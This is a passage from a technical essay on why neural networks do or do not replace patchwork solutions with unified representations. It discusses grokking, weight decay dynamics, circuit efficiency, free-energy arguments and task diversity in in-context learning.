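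The match breaks if the steps are infinitely small, because certain differences between neighbouring layers, the counterpart of w² − v², then stay fixed throughout training, and the network retains traces of its initial weights. If the residual depends on the input, the third step of the proof fails. Weight decay also breaks the match, because it balances the sizes of the weights instead of the sizes of their gradients. In real models the match is far from perfect. Ziyin and Chuang cite a similarity score of around 0.2, whereas their theorem gives 1.

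The proof shows that a network can still change once its loss is at a minimum, but it is less informative about patchworks. All the minima in the model compute the same function, and a linear unit cannot switch off for half of the inputs as a rectifier can, so the model has no equivalent of the 40-unit network that noise could break up. Two networks with the same patchwork would also match perfectly, and weight decay breaks the match but often brings on grokking, so matching and unification must be different properties.

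### How long a patchwork lasts

Sheppard and colleagues did enough long control runs in their work on organisers to test Freeborn's claim that memorisation lasts indefinitely without weight decay. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. They counted a network as having grokked when it answered at least 99% of the other half correctly.

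| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Step limit | Median step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8 of 8 | 150,000 | 98,000 |
| None | 8 of 8 | 4,000,000 | 1,255,000 |

Without weight decay, grokking took about 13 times as long, but it happened with every random seed. At 512 problems per step, the median run went through its training set about 138,000 times before grokking. Stopping that run after 150,000 steps, the limit for the runs with weight decay, would have made the network look stuck.

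"Indefinitely" is therefore wrong as a general claim. We can't tell from these runs which force moved the networks, because they used small random batches, cross-entropy and AdamW, so gradient noise, margin growth and slingshots could all have contributed. It also doesn't follow that every network eventually escapes. The network that Prieto and colleagues trained on a smaller share of the problems (40% of the sums modulo 113) lost its training signal before it made any progress.

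Memorisation is also an unusually fragile kind of patchwork when a simple rule fits every example. A network with a few broad patches, each fitting thousands of examples, may gain much less margin from replacing them, and the control runs don't test that case.

A weaker version of Freeborn's premise still holds in practice. A force that takes a million steps to have an effect on a problem with 9,312 possible inputs may be too slow to matter in a shorter training run.

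### Models whose loss stays above zero

One could object that this argument doesn't apply to language models. They never fit their training text perfectly, so the remaining error should lead gradient descent to keep improving whatever is inefficient.

A loss above zero doesn't imply a useful gradient. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text shows which will follow. The best a model can do is give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its average loss is then 0.67, and each example still produces a residual, but the residuals cancel on average. Much of a language model's loss may be of this kind.

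This leftover noise could still cause drift, as errors in the targets do. But the theorem about matching representations requires noise that is independent of the input, and in text the uncertainty depends heavily on the context. The next word is almost certain after "once upon a" but hard to predict at the start of a sentence.

The rest of the loss comes from things that the model could predict better, and here unification competes with every other improvement. Suppose a model's patches handle 95% of additions, and additions make up one prediction in 10,000. If a unified adder reduced the loss by 2 on each addition that the patches get wrong, the average loss would fall by 0.00001. Reducing the loss by only 0.01 on a common construction that affects one prediction in 20 would lower the average loss by 0.0005, fifty times as much.

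Replacing the patches with a unified representation gains almost nothing on the 95% of additions that already work. The benefit comes almost entirely from fixing the failed additions, and an extra patch can fix some of those too. A patch that covers half of them gets half the benefit, and it can begin to help sooner than a unified representation.

The objection has some merit against pure memorisation. A language model is constantly trained on new text, and a list of stored sums fails on any sum that isn't in it, so the residual error keeps coming back. A heuristic that works for a whole range of numbers also handles new sums within that range. Continual new data should therefore remove the narrowest patches first and put little pressure on broad ones to change.

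Softmax collapse is less likely to explain why patchworks persist in these models. Barron and colleagues note that margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Prieto and colleagues tried their methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters. With the ordinary softmax, the right next token was among the model's top five guesses 60.5% of the time. StableMax reduced this to 51.9%, and removing the scaling direction gave 59.6%. If a lost training signal had been limiting the model's accuracy, we would expect at least one of these changes to have raised it.

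A shortage of units could create pressure to reorganise. Replacing a 40-unit patchwork with a 22-unit shared circuit doesn't lower the loss by itself, but it frees 18 units for other work. If a shared circuit already exists alongside the patchwork, the network can gradually shift inputs to it and reassign the patchwork's units, and the loss can fall along the way. If no shared circuit has formed yet, those 18 units are still in use, and the gradient carries no information about what they could do instead.

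## How weight decay moves a network between solutions

Weight decay keeps acting on a network after its residuals reach zero. At every step it shrinks each weight by a small fixed proportion, and the weight keeps shrinking unless the loss gradient counteracts the decay. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay strength λ of 1, a weight with no effect on the loss would halve about every 700 steps. Weight decay therefore moves the network along the zero-loss set, where the training loss is flat, towards a smaller parameter norm. Whether this leads to a unified solution depends on how large a norm each solution requires.

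### A fast fit and a slow drift

Boursier and colleagues proved that training with a small weight decay has two phases. They add a penalty to the training loss F, so that training minimises

F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where w stands for all the weights together and ‖w‖ is the parameter norm. In the first phase the penalty is too weak to matter, and the network follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay until it reaches a set of points where the gradient of F is zero. The second phase begins at times of order 1/λ. The network then drifts along this set, always in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without leaving it. With λ = 0.001, this takes on the order of 1,000 units of time, or 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

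The network drifts because part of weight decay's pull points along the zero-loss set, where the loss has no slope to oppose it. The rest points away from the set, and the gradient of the loss soon cancels it.

The theorem describes the limit as λ goes to zero, for infinitely small steps without noise. It also needs three conditions.

- The loss must be smooth, which excludes exact rectifiers.
- Without weight decay, the weights must stay bounded. This excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the training data perfectly.
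- Around the point that the first phase reaches, the points with zero gradient must form a smooth surface of local minima, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction off that surface. The two crossing lines wv = 0 fail this condition where they meet.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the test error falls during the drift or that the drift reaches the smallest possible norm. The drift can end at any point where no small move along the surface reduces the norm further, and a patchwork could be such a point.

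### Learning to add from one example

Musat (2025) proved a very similar result at about the same time in *The Geometry of Grokking* and illustrated it with a model that has only three weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its only training example has inputs 1, 1, 1 and target 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, so the zero-loss set is a plane. To add any three numbers correctly, the model needs the weights (1, 1, 1).

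Let the weights start at (2, 0, −2), where the output is 0. The three inputs are equal, so the loss raises all three weights at the same rate, by about 1 each, to (3, 1, −1). The model now fits the example, but for the inputs 2, 5 and 1 it outputs 10 instead of 8.

Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull at this point has the direction (−3, −1, 1). We can split that into (−1, −1, −1) and (−2, 0, 2). The first part would lower the output below 3, and the loss cancels it. The second leaves the sum of the weights unchanged and points straight from (3, 1, −1) to (1, 1, 1). If the loss is half the squared residual and λ = 0.01, training goes as follows:

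| Time | Weights | Output for 1, 1, 1 | Output for 2, 5, 1 | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 0.00, −2.00) | 0.00 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | (2.95, 0.99, −0.97) | 2.98 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 100 | (1.73, 1.00, 0.26) | 2.99 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| 300 | (1.10, 1.00, 0.90) | 2.99 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

The output stays slightly below 3 because weight decay never stops pulling.

The model learns addition here only because addition has the smallest norm of all the rules that fit. The rule 3x₁ fits the example equally well, but weight decay would move a model away from that rule too. The model's three weights become equal but remain separate, so the model still isn't unified.

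### Larger tests of the drift

Boursier and colleagues tested their theory on a problem that is closer to merging separate pieces. They made a 20 × 20 table of numbers from three patterns and trained a model, which could use up to ten patterns, to reproduce half of the entries. The model soon fitted those entries with several large patterns but got the hidden entries wrong. During the slow phase, all but three patterns shrank towards zero. The remaining three matched the original patterns, so the model also filled in the hidden entries correctly.

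They then trained a network of 100 rectifiers on ten points from a curve made of three rectifiers. The first fit was poor between the points, but after a long drift the network's output was a curve with only a few bends, much closer to the true one. The theorem doesn't cover rectifiers, so this suggests that the behaviour is more general than the proof.

Musat tested whether the same drift can produce the circular number codes of modular addition. In a simulation with n = 37 and 70% of the pairs for training, he updated only the first layer of a two-layer network. At each step he calculated the second-layer weights that fitted the training pairs exactly, so the training loss was always zero. Accuracy on the other pairs was no better than chance for the first 500 steps but reached 100% after about 2,000, and by then the number codes had formed circles. Reducing the norm was therefore enough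 to create the circles.

In ordinary training runs on the same type of task, Musat also compared the direction the network moved with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The two directions matched most closely during grokking. Both tests used a squared loss, and his theory doesn't extend to cross-entropy.

### The course of grokking

The best-studied cases of grokking use cross-entropy, so neither proof applies to them directly. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of all division problems modulo 97 fitted them within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Meanwhile, the loss on that other half had been rising since about step 100, even though the training loss was low.

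That run had no weight decay, but Power and colleagues found that adding it made a large difference on another task, combining rearrangements of five objects. Networks with weight decay needed less than half as many examples to generalise within 100,000 steps as networks with most of the other changes they tried. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. The researchers concluded that small weights explain only part of the benefit.

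The number of training examples strongly affected the delay. When the training set contained 25–30% of the combinations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the combinations.

Nanda and colleagues looked inside a network during this delay. They already knew which five frequencies the finished network used for addition, so they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure two further losses. The restricted loss keeps only those five frequencies in the logits and shows how well the rotation algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss removes only those five and measures performance on the training pairs, which shows how much the network can do without the algorithm. They divided training into three phases:

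| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls further | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss stayed flat while the excluded loss rose. The network still answered the training pairs correctly but relied more and more on the rotation algorithm to do so. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually in this phase and sharply during cleanup.

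The test loss dropped late because the memorising parts of the network also produced logits for unseen pairs, and these were usually wrong. If the algorithm gives the right answer a lead of 5 but the memorising parts give some wrong answer a lead of 8, the network gets the pair wrong. Once weight decay has reduced the wrong answer's lead from 8 to 3, the network gets the pair right, although the algorithm is no stronger.

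The falling weights suggest that weight decay caused the change, and Nanda and colleagues' control runs support this. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any regularisation it didn't happen. But the much longer control runs in the previous section eventually generalised without weight decay, so weight decay may only speed up a change that other forces can also produce. The two special losses are also limited in practice because researchers need to know the solution first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

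### Why memorising becomes more expensive

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues propose an explanation for why weight decay would favour the general circuit. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces logits of a given size with a smaller parameter norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can reduce its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. For grokking to occur, the more efficient circuit must also generalise and be slower to learn.

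A circuit needs extra weight to fit a new training example only if it doesn't already predict the answer. The squared norm of a general circuit therefore stays fixed as the training set grows, while that of a memorising circuit rises with almost every new example. If memorising took one unit of squared norm per example and the general circuit took 1,500 units in total, memorising would require less squared norm below 1,500 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

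They measured the norm that memorisation and the general circuit each needed to produce the same logits on addition modulo 113. For memorisation they trained networks on random labels, and for the general circuit they used large training sets and kept only the networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm. As predicted, memorising a larger set took a larger norm, while the norm of the general circuit didn't depend on the size of the set. But the norms varied widely between random seeds, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than the general ones.

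### Going back to memorisation

If training favours the circuit that needs smaller weights, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues first trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. With a small enough subset, accuracy on the missing pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed at 100%. Removing correct examples was enough to replace a general solution with a memorised one, an effect the researchers call *ungrokking*.

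The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay, λ, shouldn't affect the critical size, because changing λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor and so doesn't change which penalty is smaller. In the experiments, the curves of final accuracy against subset size were nearly the same for different values of λ. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks tested, and in most of these λ didn't affect the transition either.

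The decline is strong evidence that the norm matters, because we would not expect it if training simply improved networks over time. It also means that weight decay has no built-in tendency towards unified solutions, since with few examples it moved networks away from them.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, which the researchers call *semi-grokking*. Others stayed at an intermediate level only temporarily. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly, and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that it had found a second, more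 efficient general circuit.

Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for it but didn't require it. The results also show that there is no single critical size. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy on the remaining pairs, but networks that had already learned to add kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The outcome therefore depends on where training starts as well as on which solution has the smaller norm.

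### A blend with a cost

Without weight decay, the blend αA + (1 − α)B of a unified circuit A and a patchwork B had the same training loss for every α. Weight decay adds a penalty that depends on α. The calculation below illustrates this in a simplified case where the two circuits share no weights and each one grows or shrinks as a whole.

In a circuit with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. To supply a share α of the output, circuit A therefore needs weights that are α^(1/L) times their full size, and its squared norm is α^(2/L) times its full value. If the squared norms at full strength are 4 for A and 16 for B, the blend costs

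4α^(2/L) + 16(1 − α)^(2/L).

The result depends on the depth:

| Depth L | Cost of pure B (α = 0) | Cost of pure A (α = 1) | Cheapest blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | α = 0.8, at a cost of 3.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | α = 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | α = 1, but with a barrier near α = 0.06 |

At depth 1, the weight penalty for each circuit grows with the square of its share of the output, so supplying a fifth of the output with B adds only 0.64. The network keeps both circuits, even though A is four times as efficient by this measure.

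At depth 2, the cost falls in a straight line from 16 to 4, and weight decay removes the patchwork completely.

At depth 4, the weight penalty on each circuit grows with the square root of its share, so a small first contribution from A adds more penalty than it removes from B. Raising α from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.40 to A's penalty and removes only 0.08 from B's. The total rises from 16 to about 16.5 near α = 0.06 and doesn't fall below 16 until α passes 0.22. The pure patchwork is therefore a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there stays there, although a solution with a quarter of the penalty exists.

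A theorem by Varma and colleagues gives the same optimal blends but doesn't establish whether training can reach them. Their simulation of grokking used an effective depth of 1.2, where there is no barrier. Freeborn treats sustained pressure towards compression as a condition for unification, but in the depth-4 case his premise about stability would hold even under that pressure.

The barrier may not stop real networks. It is only 3% of the total loss here, so noise could carry a network over it, and random starting weights may already contain a weak version of A. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the general circuit grew steadily through several layers of weights with no sign of getting stuck. But a network with a broad patchwork may have less of the general circuit to build on than their network had while it was memorising.

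### When the patchwork has the smaller norm

The |x| example shows how the number of training examples can determine which solution has the smaller weight penalty. We again use the 245-parameter network, assume that each of the 20 bends in g changes the slope by 1, and leave out the biases.

If p is the size of the first-layer weights, a second-layer unit in the patchwork needs an incoming weight q and an outgoing weight r with pqr = 1. The smallest possible value of q² + r² is then 2/p, so 40 such units add at least 80/p to the squared norm. A unit in the unified solution has to receive both first-layer values, so it adds 2q² + r², which is at least 2.83/p. Twenty of them add at least 56.6/p. After adding 2p² for the first layer and choosing the p that minimizes each total, we get a squared norm of 44.2 for the patchwork and 35.1 for the unified solution. The unified solution has half as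 many units in the second layer, but its squared norm is only 21% smaller.

Suppose the training data contains only a few negative numbers, which the network can fit with five bends of the same size instead of 20. The patchwork then needs only 25 units, and its smallest squared norm is 30.9. The unified solution's is still 35.1, because it needs all 20 bends for the positive side. Weight decay now favours the patchwork, even though a unified solution would be most useful in this situation.

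This is a milder version of the result for memorisation. A patchwork can have a smaller norm than the unified solution by using a few low-norm patches for the inputs that are rare in training, without needing one patch per example. Collecting more negative examples would increase the patchwork's norm until the unified solution had the smaller norm again.

### A suitable norm is not enough

Some explanations of grokking depend on the weight norm of the whole network rather than on how much norm particular circuits need. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm and found that the training loss typically forms an L and the test loss a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data right away but generalise badly until weight decay reduces its norm to where the test loss is lowest. Using this explanation, they induced grokking in tasks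 with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

Two networks can have the same weight norm and generalise differently. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different learning rates. Some ended with the same norm and training loss but different test errors. The networks that started with a large learning rate did best.

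D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay could also help by keeping the gradients noisy. It stops the weights from growing, which keeps the cross-entropy from approaching zero and leaves the residuals large enough to produce this noise. With a large learning rate, the noise moves the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. This connects weight decay with the noise-driven drift described in the previous section, which doesn't necessarily favour a unified solution.

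Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) argue in *Grokking as Structural Inference* that a transformer must also give a minimum amount of attention to every relevant input position, and that shrinking the feedforward network's weights cannot make up for too little attention. They study a transformer with one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network, on tasks where only a few input positions determine the answer. Suppose two inputs differ at just one of these positions and have different answers. If the attention layer gives that position a weight of only 0.01, the feedforward network receives two almost identical signals. It can tell them apart only by reacting very strongly to small differences, which a limit on its norm prevents.

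Hidajat and colleagues propose a different reason for the delay in grokking. Once the feedforward network has memorised the training data, gradient starvation stalls the attention layer. They argue that weight decay has to weaken the memorised solution until errors return before the attention layer can learn which tokens to attend to. In this account, the network doesn't simply move along the zero-loss set, because the loss has to rise slightly to restart learning.

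They proved that enough attention to every relevant position is necessary for generalisation in their model. They also proved that this attention and a suitable norm are together sufficient, but only by assuming that the feedforward network finds a general solution once the attention is right. They also report that some networks with matched norms failed to generalise because their attention was in the wrong place.

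Prieto and colleagues' experiment with StableMax showed that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking either. This is consistent with the idea of efficiency, because a network can have a larger norm and still produce more logit per unit of norm. But we can't tell from the norm alone when a network is moving from a patchwork to a unified solution.

### Weight decay in language models

Language models are also trained with weight decay, but it may have a different effect there. Networks that grok are trained on the same small dataset thousands of times, whereas a language model is typically trained on most of its text about once. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, weight decay has no regularising effect when text is used only about once, and works like a change in the learning rate. In their experiments, it lowered the training loss and prevented instability when they trained in the 16-bit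 format bfloat16.

The connection with the learning rate is easiest to see in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale a unit's values to a standard size. Doubling the weights before such a layer doesn't change the output, so their size doesn't indicate how complicated the computation is, but it does affect how fast the network learns. A step of length 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only about half a degree. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each step turns them further.

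*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes how gradient updates tend to lengthen the weight vectors while weight decay shortens them, until the two effects balance and the length stabilizes. In that state weight decay mostly regulates how fast the weights change direction, instead of drawing the network towards the solution with the smallest norm as it does in Musat's example.

D'Angelo and colleagues go further and say that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser in modern deep learning. But their experiments covered image classifiers and language models, and the reversals in modular addition are hard to explain unless the penalty on weight norm matters there. The disagreement may reflect the difference between small data sets that a network sees many times and a stream of mostly new text.

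Even if the norm matters in language models, the circuit efficiency account may not apply to them. Varma and colleagues point out that it relies on a clear gap between memorising circuits and general ones. A language model could instead have heuristics in between, each covering a range of inputs. Such a heuristic needs a larger norm only when new examples fall outside its range, so weight decay may put as little pressure on broad heuristics as the loss does.

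## Other pressures towards a compact solution

Parameter norm is only one measure of how compact a solution is, and it sometimes favours a patchwork. Other measures include the number of bits needed to describe a solution and the number of weights that need precise values. Training data can also push a network towards a compact solution without any penalty, if they contain more separate cases than the network can store. A recent method directly penalises irregular activity inside the network.

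### The length of a description

Freeborn explains compression using minimum description length, a framework in which we imagine sending the data to someone else. We can send every answer, or a rule followed by the corrections it needs. The description length is the total number of bits we send.

Division modulo 97 has 9,312 problems, each with 97 possible answers. One answer takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 61,000 bits. The answer to x/y is the number z for which y × z leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. A program that tries each z in turn might take 400 bits, and it needs no extra bits to correct errors.

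A patchwork falls in between. Dividing by a fixed y is the same as multiplying by some fixed number k. For example, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. A patchwork could therefore have a separate multiplication program for each of the 96 divisors. If each program takes 300 bits and each k takes 7, the patchwork takes about 29,500 bits, roughly half as much as the table. Storing the program once, with a list of the 96 values of k, would take under 1,000 bits. Each patch compresses the answers for its own divisor, but the patchwork stores the same multiplication program 96 times.

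Ordinary training minimises only part of the description length. Cross-entropy measures the length of the corrections in bits, but not the length of the rule, so a memorised table can score as well as a division program. Program length is also hard to add to the loss, because a small change in a weight doesn't make a program slightly shorter, so there is no gradient.

Real training is far from this ideal. A 400-bit rule is shorter than a table once there are about 60 examples, but the networks that had learned addition modulo 113 went back to memorising when a few hundred examples remained. The size of the stored network doesn't distinguish the solutions either, because a transformer with 400,000 32-bit weights takes up about 13 million bits whichever one it has learned. That is about 200 times the size of the division table. A more useful measure would count only the precision that the weights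 need.

### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides such a measure for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, called the posterior, which is higher for settings that fit the data better. A solution gets a large share of the total if it fits well or if many nearby settings fit almost as well. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use Watanabe's formula for the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of that share up to a constant:

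free energy ≈ n × loss + C × ln n.

Here n is the number of examples, and C, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. The solution with the lower free energy is more probable.

The second term comes from how precisely the weights must be set. With n examples, the posterior mostly covers settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. If moving a weight by w raises the loss by w², the weight can vary over a range proportional to 1/√n, and it contributes 1/2 to C. If the loss rises only by w⁴, the range is wider and the weight contributes 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing.

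We can apply this roughly to the 245-parameter network for g(|x|), leaving out the first layer. In the patchwork, the data fix a threshold and a slope for each of the 40 second-layer units, so C is about 40. In the unified solution, each of the 20 shared units has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, but rescaling leaves one of these four free. The data therefore fix three numbers per unit, and C is about 30. With equal losses and 1,000 examples, the free energies differ by 10 × ln 1,000 ≈ 69, which makes the unified solution about 10³⁰ times as probable.

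When the losses differ, the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose a general solution has a loss of 0.51 and C = 50, while a specialised one has a loss of 0.50 and C = 150:

| Examples | Free energy, general | Free energy, specialised |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,561 | 6,382 |
| 100,000 | 51,576 | 51,727 |
| 1,000,000 | 510,691 | 502,072 |

The switch happens at about 117,000 examples. The complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n, so a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs any difference in complexity. More data therefore favour the more complex, specialised solution here.

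This is the reverse of grokking, where a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with the same training loss. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two main terms can't explain grokking, because they favour the simpler solution throughout, but the smaller terms that the formula leaves out might explain it. For example, if the two solutions have equal loss and a constant adds 500 to the free energy of the general one, perhaps because the general solution is rare among the initial possibilities, the specialised solution is more probable until 100 × ln n exceeds 500, which happens at about n = 148 examples.

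A Bayesian posterior covers every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. That path can end at a patchwork with a negligible share of the posterior, because the gradient there is zero. Also, n is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. Carroll and colleagues treat longer training as similar in effect to more data, but say the exact principle for gradient descent is still unknown.

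### More tasks than a network can store

Variety in the data should favor a shared computation once the network is too small to hold a separate patch for every context. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and must apply a rule in many contexts. A patch for one context takes 10 units, and a shared computation for all of them takes 400. Sharing uses fewer units once there are more than 40 contexts, but patches for up to 100 contexts still fit and can reach the same training loss. Beyond 100 contexts, a network that relies on patches would leave some unfitted, and sharing would lower the loss.

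In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks, M, in a controlled experiment. Each prompt gave a transformer up to 16 examples, in which the output was a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. The eight weights defined the task, and the transformer had to infer them from the prompt without changing its own parameters, which is called in-context learning. Every training prompt used a task from the same fixed list of M.

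The transformer could store the list, compare the prompt with each entry and average the entries that fit. Or it could use ridge regression, a general formula that estimates the weights from the examples alone. The list is better for familiar tasks and ridge regression for new ones. Suppose there is a single weight, the list contains only 1 and −2, and the prompt has one example, with input 1. If the output is 1, the list gives an estimate of 1 and ridge regression gives 0.8. If the output is 0.5, from a task with weight 0.5, the list still gives almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives 0.4.

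With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the list. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples per task brought the transformer closer to the list, but above it they brought it closer to ridge regression. The result above the threshold is surprising because the list has the lower training loss whenever the number of tasks is finite.

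Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first was that the transformer might only seem to generalise because it stored the tasks imprecisely. They compared it with a blurred version of the task list, tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. The second was too little training, which is unlikely to be the whole explanation because training a smaller model four times as long didn't change its threshold.

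Capacity seems to matter, though not in a simple way. The smaller model's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The larger one had about eight times as many weights and a threshold about eight times as high, as we would expect if storage were the limit. But widening the larger model further didn't raise its threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

The stored list resembles a patchwork because it has one entry per task, but it has an advantage because it uses information about which tasks can occur. These experiments therefore compare a specialised solution with a general one that has higher loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same two kinds of solution in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns.

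Carroll and colleagues used the regression task to test the free-energy account. Transformers trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the list, while those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the list, the order shown in the table of free energies above. To estimate C, the researchers made small random changes to the trained weights and measured how much the loss rose. As predicted, the estimate for the list grew with the number of tasks, and it passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary general phase appeared.

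Other results fit less well. According to the formula, enough data should always favor the list, but above the threshold the transformers never switched to it from ridge regression. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was capacity, insufficient training or a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The estimated complexity of the list also stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the list. The threshold was roughly a hundred times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found for their larger model, although both studies used regression problems with eight weights, so no fixed number of tasks is enough for every network to keep using ridge regression.

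### A race and a storage limit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) separate two effects of variety. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's stored probabilities. It can also count how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain.

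The first threshold was at about 94 chains, above which the networks developed the counting circuit instead of going on to memorise the chains. At 94 chains, some of the 64 runs developed the circuit quickly and others never did. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the two solutions, because more chains slow memorisation but hardly affect how long the counting circuit takes to form. To test this, they slowed the learning of the counting circuit, which doubled the threshold. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold.

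The researchers estimated a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, a network first learned to count but eventually memorised the chains, because that gave a lower training loss. The general phase lasted longer as the number of chains approached 7,000. By their fitted formula, it lasts about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Above 7,000, they expect the network to keep the general solution indefinitely.

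The second threshold appears to be a storage limit. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. The same model could generalise when it had enough capacity and enough different chains, but with few chains it memorised them even when it had room to represent the probabilities directly.

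For Freeborn's argument, this means that variety can affect both how easily a network finds a general solution and how stable that solution is. With more than 94 chains, the network found the general solution first, but that solution appeared to be stable only with more than about 7,000.

Adding tasks also usually means fewer examples of each, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tries to separate the two effects. When the number of less common tasks grew but their combined share of the data stayed at 10%, the model stopped retrieving stored tasks. When each task kept its own share of the data, the model kept retrieving them at every number tested, up to 256. A wider model could store more tasks before it stopped retrieving them, from 32 at a width of 32 to about 390 at a width of 512.

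This suggests that the shortage of data per task causes the switch, but the result is hard to extend to Raventós and colleagues' experiment, where more data per task strengthened the general solution above the threshold. The two experiments covered very different numbers of tasks, and 256 tasks may have been too few to cross that threshold.

The effect of training on more tasks also depends on whether the learner can form new features. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that can with one that can't, using 24 to 192 tasks and a fixed total of 1.2 million prompts. More tasks narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new tasks for both learners. The learner with fixed features improved on new tasks but also got worse on familiar ones, whereas the other learner's gap narrowed mainly because it improved on new tasks.

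Something similar may happen in language models. Sheppard and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues (2026), who argue that language models memorise their training data until there is more data than they can memorise, after which a transition similar to grokking begins. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a model might therefore have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of rare topics. This is still a hypothesis, since a large dataset may still contain little about a particular topic.

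### Penalising irregular activity

Sheppard and colleagues' unified factored organizers, or UFOs, apply pressure to activity instead of weights. An organiser is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. It receives the activity of the main network, whose training loss becomes

task loss + β × (average squared reconstruction error).

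The strength β starts at zero and rises early in training, so that the main network can begin to fit the data first. Rescaling the activity to mean 0 and variance 1 before it reaches the organiser prevents the main network from lowering the penalty by making all its activity small.

Each training step has two parts:

1. The main network changes its weights to reduce the total loss, while the organiser stays fixed.
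2. The organiser learns to reconstruct the activity better, but only from the examples it already reconstructs best.

The selection in the second part prevents the organiser from adapting to irregular activity. If its squared errors on four examples are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 4, the last accounts for over 98% of the total, so an ordinary update would mostly train the organiser to reproduce that irregular value. If the organiser learns only from the first three, the large error stays in the main network's loss, so the main network has to change to reduce it. In the division experiments, the organiser eventually learned from only the best 10% of examples.

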